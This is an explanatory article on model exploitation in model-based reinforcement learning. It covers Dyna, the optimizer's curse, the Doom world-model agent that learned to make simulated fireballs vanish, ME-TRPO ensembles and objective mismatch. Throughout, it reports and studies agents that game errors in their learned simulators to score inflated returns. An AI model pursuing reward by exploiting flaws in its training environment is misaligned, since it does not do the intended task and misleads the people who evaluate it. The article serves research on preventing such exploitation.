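# How agents trained in learned world models exploit the models' errors, and why too much synthetic data makes them worse

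## How an agent learns from a model of its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the agent learns from the environment itself, as when a robot tries to walk, falls, and adjusts. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts how the environment responds to its actions, and then practises on the predictions. This can greatly reduce the real experience it needs. But the predictions are never exact, and an agent that searches for high predicted reward tends to find situations where the model predicts too much reward. Researchers call this model exploitation. Predicted experience can also harm an agent in several other ways that are easy to confuse with model exploitation.

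### States, rewards and values

At each step, the agent observes the current state of the environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives −4 units and returns to state 65, where action 2 now yields 5 units and leads to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because environments can be random. The state, action, reward and next state from one step make up a transition, and a sequence of steps is a rollout.

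An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A good policy produces a large discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ in several ways, including as an interest rate and as the probability of living another step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, in this case 100.

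Alongside the policy, many agents learn a critic, a function that estimates the discounted future reward that follows from a given state and action. Most methods train the critic by bootstrapping, which moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. This avoids waiting until the end of a rollout for the total reward. Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 8. The agent takes the action, receives 2, and reaches a state where the estimate for its next action is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and training moves the 8 some way toward 11. If the 10 was wrong, the target is also wrong, and over many updates the error spreads back to all the states that lead there. An estimate is called an overestimate or an underestimate by comparison with the return the policy actually obtains.

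These agents keep real transitions in a store called a replay buffer and repeatedly draw small batches from it for training, because the transitions are too valuable to use only once.

### Fitting a world model

A world model predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. It is trained by supervised learning on recorded transitions. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood. When there are few states, this only requires counting how often each outcome followed each state and action. In the record above, the agent tried action 2 in state 65 twice, reaching state 15 once and state 44 once, so a counting model gives each a probability of one half and predicts an average reward of 6.

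A robot's state is a long list of joint angles and speeds that never recurs exactly, so a neural network has to generalise from similar cases. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses networks that output the mean and variance of a bell curve over the next state and reward. Such a network returns a prediction for any state and action, including combinations that nobody has recorded. The agent can therefore practise on those combinations, but the network's errors can also be largest there.

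The model learns to fit the data, while the policy learns to maximise reward. Mixing these objectives would be a mistake because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, updating a model to maximise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it more accurate.

### The Dyna loop

In 1990, Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, the standard way of combining real and predicted experience. Its modern form is a loop that works as follows.

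1. The agent takes an action in the real environment, following its current policy.
2. It stores the resulting real transition in the replay buffer.
3. The training procedure refits the world model to the buffer, at every step or at intervals.
4. The program picks a state from the buffer, lets the current policy choose an action there, and takes the reward and next state from the model. The result is a synthetic transition. Feeding the predicted state back into the model and repeating gives a longer synthetic rollout; Janner and colleagues describe the original Dyna as the special case of length one.
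5. The critic and the policy train on a mixture of real and synthetic transitions, with the same update rule for both.

Sutton's first programs did this one transition at a time, with tables instead of neural networks. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the idea on a six-by-nine maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For every real step, the program took k hypothetical steps in its learned model. With k = 0, which is plain trial and error, the path to the goal shortened over many trips, while with k = 100 the program generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. After the first trip, the agent has learned only the last step before the goal, and without a model each further trip adds about one more step to the known route. The hypothetical steps speed this up by carrying the goal's value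 back through the maze while the agent is still partway through its second trip.

Trials in a maze are easy to run, so reducing their number there only demonstrates the method. On physical systems, needing fewer trials is the main reason to use a model, because robots are slow and they break. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) compares a world model to data augmentation, the practice of artificially enlarging a training set, except that the augmentation procedure is itself learned. A model also helps because the buffer is full of actions that older policies chose, and the current policy might act differently in the same states. The model can predict the outcome of the current policy's action in any state without a new trial.

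An agent can learn from a mix of real transitions and synthetic ones generated by the model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) describe this mix by S, the fraction of each training batch that is synthetic. At S = 0, the agent learns only from real transitions. At S = 0.95, the setting of a widely used method called MBPO, a batch of 100 holds 95 synthetic transitions and 5 real ones. They found that returns fell as S rose on two simulated body-control tasks.

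A high share is not harmful in itself, though. Sutton's agent with k = 100 learned the maze fastest, and its S, counted in updates, was 100/101, or about 0.99. But that maze was deterministic and had a few dozen squares, so a table could record every move exactly. The effect of a large S depends on the model's errors and on what the learner does with them.

### How optimisation selects errors

*RENEW* (2026) gives a fairly standard description of model exploitation, in which a policy trained in an imperfect model finds transitions that the model misestimates and uses them to reach artificially high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. The term has no single origin. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), it became established after 2018, though engineers in control theory and robot simulation had worried about the same problem well before then.

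For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe route, which it knows gives a reward of 5, and a jump that gives 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The jump succeeds 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 3 and the agent should take the safe route. But the agent has only three recorded attempts at the jump, and by luck two of them succeeded. A model that estimates the success rate from these counts puts it at two thirds and the expected reward at 6.7, so the planner chooses the jump.

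The fitted estimate for the jump is unbiased, since its average over all the records that three tries could produce is exactly 3. But two or more successes in three tries happen with probability 0.22, so with a single jump the planner chooses wrongly about one time in five. If there are ten different jumps, all equally bad and each tried three times, the chance that at least one looks better than the safe route is 1 − 0.784^10, or 0.91. Because the planner picks the option with the highest estimate, one lucky record is enough to make it choose a jump over the safe route.

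| Jumps on offer | Chance that the planner jumps | Average predicted value of its choice | Average real value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.13 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 7.32 | 3.18 |

As the number of options grows, the predicted value rises and the real value falls, even though the model's quality stays the same. A planner that ignored the model and always took the safe route would get 5 in every row.

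Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. If all options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the true value of the best-looking of three options will fall short of its estimate by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With thirty options, the shortfall is about 2 standard deviations, according to textbook figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In reinforcement learning, the options are whole policies. Sutton's maze has 47 open squares with four moves in each, so there are about 2 × 10^28 ways to assign a move to every square. The formula doesn't apply directly to that number, because policies share most of their transitions and their errors are therefore far from independent. Still, a policy optimiser has far more opportunities to find an overestimated option than the planner with ten jumps.

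A model's error harms the agent when it reverses the order of the agent's options. If the jump were really worth 6 and the model put it at 10, the agent would receive less than predicted, but jumping would still be the right choice, so this would not be exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its formal definition of exploitation on a reversal in the order of two policies.

Trying each jump thirty times instead of three reduces the chance that a given jump looks better than the safe route from 0.22 to about 0.006. In the Dyna loop, the agent also tends to collect the data that corrects its mistake, because it acts on that mistake. After one failed jump, the record is two successes in four, and the jump's estimated value is 5, the same as the safe route's. A second failure lowers the estimate to 4, and the planner chooses the safe route. Exploitation is therefore most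 dangerous where this correction is missing or slow: when the agent trains for a long time between real trials, when it learns from a fixed dataset, or when the first real failure does serious harm.

### Three other harms

The errors in the jump estimates were random, and random errors do harm even when nothing selects for them. If the model scatters its predicted next states around the true one, the critic trains on noisy targets and learns more slowly, or fails to distinguish states that it should. But errors without a consistent direction partly cancel over many synthetic transitions. Exploitation occurs when the agent's choices depend on the errors. If a coin toss had decided which jumps to try, the results would have exceeded the estimates about as much as they fell short.

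Errors can also compound without an optimiser choosing the actions. A one-step model predicts further ahead by taking its own output as its next input, and *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how small one-step errors can grow in this way until the prediction is useless. If each step magnifies the existing error by 10% and adds 1 millimetre, the prediction is off by 16 millimetres after ten steps and by more than a metre after fifty. Janner shows a learned model predicting the result of a 450-step sequence of actions, with a regular wave-like motion gradually dissolving in the prediction. The sequence was fixed in advance, so no optimiser was selecting actions to exploit the model's errors. In practice, compounding and exploitation often occur together, because a long synthetic rollout drifts into states where the model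 is poor and an optimiser can then exploit the errors there. *Physical AI* names both as drawbacks of longer imagined rollouts.

The remaining harm comes from the opposite error, systematic pessimism. Take a jump that really succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 7 on average, but failed in two of its three recorded tries. Its estimated value is 3.3, so the planner takes the safe route, never jumps again, and never collects the transitions that would correct the model. Overestimating an action, by contrast, encourages the agent to try it and gather the data that tests the estimate. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil likewise argue that a critic's underestimates are harder to correct than its overestimates, because a policy that maximises expected return avoids the undervalued regions, and only purely exploratory actions would reach them.

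Sutton found that agents could discover some errors in their models but miss others when a maze changed partway through. He tested two versions of a program called Dyna-Q, one of which received a bonus for trying actions it had not taken for a long time. In one maze, a wall closed the short path after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened elsewhere. Both versions ran into the wall and found the new path after about 800 steps, while an older Dyna program earned almost no further reward. In the other maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but the old route stayed open. Only the version with the bonus found the shortcut. The other programs kept using the old route because it still worked and their models did not include the shortcut. Before the change, however, the version with the bonus earned slightly less reward than the one without it.

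All four harms concern a policy or critic that learns from a model's output. In the Dyna loop, the world model itself trains only on real transitions, so these harms differ from the degradation of generative models that train on text or images produced by earlier models.

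## The Doom agent trained inside its own model

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. They recorded random play, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained the agent only on the model's predictions, so the synthetic share of its training data was 1. A shorter version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

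In this level, called Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The agent earns one point for every step it survives, and a game stops after 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games. An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps.

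### Three networks and 10,000 random games

The agent had three parts. The first, a variational autoencoder, compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 64 numbers. The second, a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, used those numbers and the agent's action to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and the probability that the agent would die. It predicted a mixture of five bell curves for each number instead of a single value, because the same scene can continue in different ways, such as a monster firing or not firing.

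The third part, the controller, chose the actions. It was a linear function with 1,088 weights, one for each input. The inputs were the 64 numbers for the current frame and 1,024 numbers from the recurrent network's memory. The other two parts together had about 6.1 million parameters.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the compressor and the recurrent network on 10,000 games of random play. They then tuned the controller with an evolution strategy, a method that tries many settings of the weights and draws the next batch from around the best ones. Each generation had 64 candidates, each scored by its average survival time over 16 rollouts. The rollouts took place inside the recurrent network, which took its own predicted frames as input until it predicted the agent's death. Ha's guide to reproducing the work, *World Models Experiments* (2018), mentions a run of nearly 1,800 generations, with little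 improvement after the first 200. The full run comes to about 1.8 million imagined games, or about 180 for every recorded one.

The evolution strategy used only the total score of each rollout, without a critic or bootstrapping, so an inflated score could only come from the world model.

### Fireballs that vanished

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, groups the case with agents that pursued a sound objective, in this case survival, in a flawed environment.

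Ha and Schmidhuber give two explanations. One is distribution shift, in which the controller visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Random players died after 210 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 108, so very few recorded games can have come near the 2,100-step limit. The recordings also contained little sustained, purposeful movement. The evolution strategy kept whichever movements led to favourable predictions in these unfamiliar situations.

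The other explanation is that the controller had access to the model's hidden state, the memory that made up 1,024 of its 1,088 inputs. Inside the model, this memory determines what happens next, apart from random draws. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, when a normal player only sees the screen. The controller could respond to memory patterns that preceded a fireball by choosing movements that pushed the memory away from them. In the real game, the recurrent network still supplies its memory to the controller, but changing that memory has no effect on the monsters.

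This second explanation is plausible, but Ha and Schmidhuber didn't test it by training a Doom controller without the memory. Such a controller would probably play worse. In a car-racing game, where they trained the controller in the real environment, it scored 906 with the memory and 632 without. The memory holds information about motion that a single frame lacks. If the second explanation is right, the same inputs that help a controller play well also help it exploit the model.

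### The temperature experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber tried to prevent exploitation by raising the model's temperature, τ, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. To generate a frame, the program picks one of the five bell curves for each number and then draws a value from that curve. At τ = 1, it uses the probabilities the network learned. A higher temperature makes the choice among the curves more even and widens each curve, while a lower temperature does the opposite.

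For example, suppose the network gives a monster a 90% chance of holding its fire and a 10% chance of shooting. Applying a temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance of a shot falls to 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 it is below one in a billion. At τ = 1.3, it rises to about 16%.

The table gives the average number of steps that controllers trained at five temperatures survived in the model and in 100 real games, with standard deviations.

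| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 ± 108 |

The agent trained at 0.10 had a nearly perfect score in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would then get a nearly perfect score, so the evolution strategy had no basis for selecting one controller over another. The agent probably played badly in the game for this reason, rather than because it had learned to exploit the model's errors. The controller trained at 0.50 may have failed in the same way, although Ha and Schmidhuber only describe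 the problem at 0.10.

Exploitation is more likely to explain part of the result at temperature 1.00, where the controller survived 277 fewer steps in the game than in the model. It still passed the 750-step threshold in the game, so it must have learned to dodge real fireballs as well. Some of the shortfall could also come from the model being too easy for every policy. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report the random policy's score inside the model, which would help separate these explanations because that policy wasn't optimised against the model's errors.

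The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the game than in the model, and beat the previous best reported score of 820. The standard deviations are very large because they measure the spread between individual games. The standard error of the average over 100 games is a tenth as large, or about 56 steps for the score of 1092. The improvement of 224 steps over the controller trained at 1.00 is about three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to lucky games. However, the deviations don't include variation between training runs, and a second controller trained at the same temperature might have scored quite differently.

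Raising the temperature to 1.30 reduced the real score to 753, barely above the threshold. In a very random model, fireballs move unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies through bad luck, which makes it harder to learn what works. Scores at 1.30 also varied much less between games, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe the agent's strategy as less risky.

Scores inside the model fell with every increase in temperature, while scores in the real game rose to a peak at 1.15 and then fell. Finding a good temperature therefore required tests in the real game, which could be a serious drawback where real trials are expensive.

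Wellmer and Kwok (2021) partly replicated these results in *Dropout's Dream Land*. They trained a controller without adjusting the temperature and measured 849 ± 499 steps over 1,000 real games, close to the original 868, but they could not reproduce the temperature results. *World Models Experiments* uses a temperature of 1.25 in the released code and gives an expected average above 900. The evidence that a slightly higher temperature helps in Doom therefore comes mainly from the original researchers.

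### Why added randomness can help

Roboticists had used the same defence in the 1990s. For *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in a hand-written simulator with no noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. Controllers evolved with realistic noise transferred very well to the robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* concludes from early studies that if the simulated noise can't match reality, too much is better than too little. The Doom results loosely fit this rule, since halving the temperature ruined the agent and raising it by 30% did not, though these changes aren't equal in size.

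*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains why noise might work. Some features of a simulator correspond to something real, while others only fill gaps so that the simulation can run. A controller that relies on the second kind will probably fail in reality. If the designer randomises those features enough, relying on them no longer works even in the simulator, and the controllers that score reliably are those that use the features with real counterparts.

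Suppose a trick for extinguishing fireballs works 99% of the time in the original model but 80% of the time with added noise. An agent that depends on it will survive 30 fireballs with probability 0.74 without the noise and about 0.001 with it. Dodging should suffer less, because the agent can keep watching the fireball and adjust its position. Jakobi likewise expects behaviour that constantly corrects itself to tolerate inaccuracies better.

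The designer of a hand-written simulator can often tell which features merely fill gaps, but nobody has labelled those features in a learned model. Raising the temperature therefore randomises accurate predictions along with wrong ones. Temperature also changes how often monsters fire, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of making the model's errors harder to exploit from the benefit of giving the agent more fireballs to practise dodging.

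Wellmer and Kwok provide better evidence that it helps to stop the controller from exploiting the model's errors. At each step of the controller's training, they randomly switched off about a tenth of the recurrent network's input and memory units, a technique called dropout, so the controller practised in a slightly different model every time. (Training several separate models, called an ensemble, also gives this variety but takes more computation.) The average Doom score rose from 849 to 933. In car racing, with the controller now trained entirely inside the model, it rose from 388 to 610.

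Dropout made the randomised car-racing model's predictions worse on test data. A controller trained in the same model with the random switching turned off scored −36, about as badly as random driving. This suggests that the variation itself helped, because the controller had no fixed set of errors to exploit.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) asked whether adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic model would work as well as the mixture of bell curves. Wellmer and Kwok ran a related test in car racing, adding Gaussian noise to the frames predicted by their ordinary model. Noise with variance 0.01 raised the score from 388 to 442, but noise with variance 1 lowered it to 180. Small amounts of noise may therefore help, but less than dropout did.

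### What randomness cannot repair

Adding noise to a model's predictions can disrupt behaviour that depends on precise errors, but it can't supply events that are missing from the model. If the model never predicts a fireball, noise will mostly distort its predictions of a room without fireballs. A higher temperature can make a rare event more common, but only if the network already gives it some probability.

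Consistent errors can also remain after randomness is added. In the Doom model, the agent died only when the predicted probability of death was above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing deaths at random. But under this rule, an agent could stay forever in a state with a predicted 40% chance of death per step, whereas a player who really faced that risk would survive ten steps only 0.6% of the time. There is no evidence that the controller exploited this. Raising the temperature would not change the rule, so a policy could exploit it even in a very noisy model.

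The experiment also covered only one game, and one unusually well suited to a model fitted to random play. A random player meets fireballs almost immediately, and a skilled player mainly faces the same kind of situation for longer. In many games, random play would never reach the later stages, and no amount of noise would add them to the model. Another NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern. For their car-racing model, Wellmer and Kwok instead used an expert policy, which they had trained in the real game, to choose the actions 90% of the time.

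Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge the limitation and propose refitting the model on the agent's own experience. This resembles the Dyna loop, but with a full round of controller training between refits. They also suggest rewarding the controller for reaching real situations that the model predicts badly, so it collects the most useful data. They didn't try this on Doom because a single round was enough to solve the level.

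Refitting the world model on the controller's real games addresses the cause of the fireball exploit more directly than adding noise does. When the controller tries to extinguish real fireballs and fails, those failures become data that can correct the model, just as failed jumps corrected the planner's estimates. Later agents that train entirely in imagination refit their models this way. But if each round of training took 200 generations, the controller would play about 200,000 imagined games between refits, which would give it many chances to find new errors.

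## Policies that improve in the model and get worse in reality: ME-TRPO

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) provides the standard early evidence that a policy can exploit a world model even when the model is regularly refitted. Kurutach and colleagues trained simulated robots in such a model and compared the return it predicted with the return the robots actually obtained. They also proposed ME-TRPO, which uses an ensemble instead of a single model. Newer methods have since replaced ME-TRPO but kept several of its parts.

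### One model, two diverging curves

Kurutach and colleagues started with the simplest version of the loop. In each round, the agent fits one neural network to its real transitions, then improves its policy inside that network until the predicted return stops rising. They supplied the true reward function, so only wrong predictions about movement could inflate the score.

The "real" environments were six simulations in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Swimmer, Snake, Hopper, Half Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. In all but Humanoid, the reward was mainly forward speed. The plain method was very unstable in the harder environments.

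Kurutach and colleagues found the clearest evidence of exploitation when they ran ME-TRPO on Swimmer with a single network instead of an ensemble. By the end of each round of policy optimisation, predicted return had risen and real return had fallen. This is stronger evidence than the gap between model and game scores in Doom, because optimising in a model that is merely too easy wouldn't necessarily make the policy perform worse in the real environment.

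The usual protections against overfitting help little here. Held-out data only tests the network's predictions on states like those in its training set, and the policy is moving away from those states. Testing the policy from new starting positions is also a weak check if the same network computes the score, because the network will repeat its mistakes.

### How ME-TRPO works

Each round of ME-TRPO has five steps.

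1. The current policy acts in the environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for Humanoid), and the agent adds the transitions to its dataset.
2. The training procedure fits several networks to this dataset. They differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts of 100 or 200 steps. At every step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state.
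4. An existing algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), improves the policy while limiting how much each update can change its choice of actions.
5. After every five updates, the program estimates the policy's return in each network separately. Optimisation continues as long as the policy improves in more than 70% of them. If it fails this check for 25 updates, the round ends and the agent returns to the real environment.

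The policy trains only on imagined data, so its synthetic share is 1, as in Doom. Each update uses a batch of 50,000 imagined steps, so even a round of 25 updates uses 1.25 million, more than 400 for every real step collected in that round.

Random switching makes it harder for the policy to exploit an error that only one network has. Suppose the policy can exploit the error only if the one flawed network out of five predicts five steps in a row. If a single randomly chosen network predicted each whole rollout, the policy could exploit the error in a fifth of all rollouts. With switching, the chance that the flawed network predicts any given five steps in a row is (1/5)^5, or 1 in 3,125.

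The stopping rule covers a different case. Suppose one network wrongly predicts that a lurching gait will return 10 units more than the current gait, while the other four correctly predict that it will return 2 units less. The average predicted change is still +0.4, so a policy trained on the average would adopt the gait. But the gait improves the return in only 20% of the networks, far below the rule's threshold.

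TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. ME-TRPO set this limit at 0.01. If the policy draws a single action from a bell curve of fixed width, one update can move the centre of the curve by up to about 0.14 standard deviations.

### What the experiments found

ME-TRPO matched the returns of leading model-free methods, which learn without a world model, using about 100 times less real data. But it required a lot of computation. Training on one graphics processor took about 10 hours for Swimmer and four and a half days for Ant, with most of that time spent fitting the networks.

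Kurutach and colleagues also compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks. Real performance kept improving as they added networks, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant, whose movements are harder to model.

Using several networks did not by itself stop the policy from exploiting model errors. The policy still overfitted when the next state was the mean or median of five predictions, and on Half Cheetah its performance fell late in training. When one randomly chosen network was kept for a whole rollout, the policy could still exploit that network's errors. Picking a network at random at every step was the most reliable choice across the tasks.

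In tests of stopping rules, stopping after a fixed number of updates worked well when the number suited the task. The ensemble rule worked without this tuning. Surprisingly, a rule that used the policy's true return was not the best, even though it should have been an ideal check. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it was too cautious, so the agent explored little and its networks learned from poor data. This fits the earlier example of the jumps, where acting on a wrong prediction produced the data that corrected it. On a physical robot, those mistakes could be expensive.

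Later evidence suggests that stopping rules can easily fail. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that repeatedly refines a sequence of actions inside a fixed learned model. On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 57.6% after 11 refinements and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. A rule that stops planning only when predicted progress stalls will therefore run well past the peak.

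Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping the planner when predictions disagreed too much, but this did not reliably separate harmful from useful refinement. Stricter settings sometimes helped on one task but stopped the planner too early on others. An ensemble raised success on Wall by changing how the planner scored its options rather than when it stopped.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can reveal errors caused by too little data. Separately trained networks should make similar predictions where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, their predictions depend more on their random starting weights and tend to differ. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures this disagreement as the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble's mean.

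But disagreement is only part of the error. For any prediction,

average squared error of the networks = squared error of their mean + disagreement.

Suppose five networks predict a robot's speed as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the true speed is 1.5. The variance of their predictions is 0.004, while the squared error of their mean is 0.25. The networks agree closely but are all wrong, and the error can't be detected from their predictions alone.

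The 70% rule is also less reliable when the networks share errors. Suppose each of five networks has a 30% chance of overrating a bad gait. At least four of them will overrate it only about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same error. The ensemble removes many of the errors specific to single networks, so the remaining exploits will mostly depend on shared errors.

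Such errors can come from shared training data or from missing inputs. In the jump example, every model that counts the same three lucky attempts would estimate the same success rate of two thirds. ME-TRPO's networks also trained on identical data, and none of them had information about contact with the ground, which leaves the same gap in every network's predictions for a walking robot.

Singh (2026) measured the problem in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. The simulator's designers used disagreement among five predictors to penalise behaviour where the predictions were uncertain. Over 100-step predictions, disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But even one step ahead, the actual error was 8.3 times larger than the disagreement. Each predictor shared 89% of its parameters with the others. In Singh's own ensembles,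 fully separate networks came closer to the right scale but still understated the error. The study covers one robot and one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect on a real agent is unknown.

Disagreement may also rank errors poorly where good ranking matters most for an optimiser. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), it ranked errors fairly well on behaviour like the task policy's (a correlation of 0.678) but hardly at all on random behaviour (0.027).

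In some image-based models, disagreement can shrink as the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. When they started 50-step rollouts in unfamiliar states, the predictions drifted back toward familiar ones. Disagreement soon fell to normal levels while the predicted body positions moved further from the truth. The model also predicted too much reward, probably because the states most familiar to a trained agent are often those where it does well.

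### Objective mismatch

A better-fitted model may not fix shared errors, because training improves a model's average accuracy over its dataset, while the policy may depend on a few transitions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded transitions decide whether a robot falls. Model A has an error of 1 on every transition. Model B has an error of 0.9 on the 990 ordinary transitions and 5 on the 10 decisive ones. Model B has a lower average error, 0.94, but its error on the decisive transitions is five times as large as Model A's.

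Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this conflict between the two objectives in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They tested how well a model's likelihood, the standard measure of fit, predicts the reward of an agent that plans with that model. They used 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the half cheetah. For each task, they measured likelihood on three kinds of data.

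| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Behaviour of the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. Some of this mismatch is harmless. In cartpole, the agent Lambert and colleagues trained reached the maximum reward of 180 well before its models reached their best likelihood, so further accuracy couldn't improve the reward. The half-cheetah result on expert data is hard to interpret because the models fell into two groups, which the researchers connect to an early failure from which some runs never recovered.

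They deliberately tried to build a model that had high likelihood but was bad for planning. They started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and used an evolution strategy to adjust the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search favoured changes that lowered the planner's reward and heavily penalised any loss of likelihood. Reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around step 25, where a small change in the predictions had a large effect on the outcome.

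This proves that a harmful model can fit the data as well as a useful one. Lambert and colleagues searched for the harmful model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. Their search also changed the model, whereas ordinary exploitation changes the policy while the model stays fixed. Objective mismatch is a broader problem than exploitation, since a model can also waste its capacity on irrelevant states and leave the agent with poor plans even when no optimiser exploits its errors.

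As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path. This helped cartpole agents learn from small datasets, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Focusing too narrowly on the path also hurt performance, because the model could not predict what would happen when the agent strayed from it.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) later reviewed 46 papers that propose solutions. The most common approach trains the model to predict the value of future states correctly, even if its predictions of the states themselves are wrong. MuZero, an agent that learned chess and Go, works this way. Training for value brings the model's objective closer to the policy's, but a model that predicts values well on past data may still predict them badly for the states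 a new policy visits.

### The policy and the model as two players

The mismatch also changes over time, because each new policy produces different data and a different policy scores best in each new model. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes this as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy to maximise return in the current model. The other chooses a model to minimise prediction error on the real transitions that the current policy produces.

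The game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing alone. The model then predicts the policy's real behaviour accurately, and no other policy looks better in the model. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that at an approximate equilibrium the policy's real return falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

ε_π + √ε_M / (1 − γ)² + D / (1 − γ).

Here ε_π is how far the policy's return in the model falls short of the best possible there, and ε_M is the model's prediction error on the policy's own data. D measures the difference between the states the best policy would visit in the model and those it would visit in reality. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so small model errors can have a large effect over long horizons.

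More computation and data can shrink ε_π and ε_M, but not necessarily D. For example, the agent that undervalued a good jump could be in equilibrium on the safe route, because its model predicts that route perfectly and neither player can improve by changing. An equilibrium only prevents the model from overestimating how well the agent's current policy will do.

To reach an equilibrium, Rajeswaran and colleagues let one player change slowly while the other adapts fully. When the policy is the leader, the agent fits the model closely to recent data and then makes a small change to the policy. When the model is the leader, the agent optimises the policy as far as it can and then adjusts the model gradually, using all the data collected so far.

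They compared these schedules with two simpler ones on four simulated robot tasks, including turning a pen in a 24-joint hand. When the policy and the model took small steps at the same time, learning was slow. When both were optimised fully in every round, the agent made no consistent progress. It learned steadily under both leader-and-follower schedules. All four versions used ensembles, so an ensemble was evidently not enough to stabilise training when the policy and model both changed quickly.

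The best choice of leader depended on what changed in the environment. When the length of a robot's forearm changed during training, the agent with the policy as leader recovered faster, because data from the old arm quickly stopped influencing its model. The agent with the model as leader adapted faster when the goals moved, because its model covered a wider range of situations.

Rajeswaran and colleagues place ME-TRPO close to the policy-as-leader approach, but note that in practice it doesn't strongly enforce cautious policy changes. TRPO limits each update, but a round contains at least 25 of them. Twenty-five updates in the same direction could move the centre of an action's bell curve by 3.5 standard deviations before the agent collected any new data.

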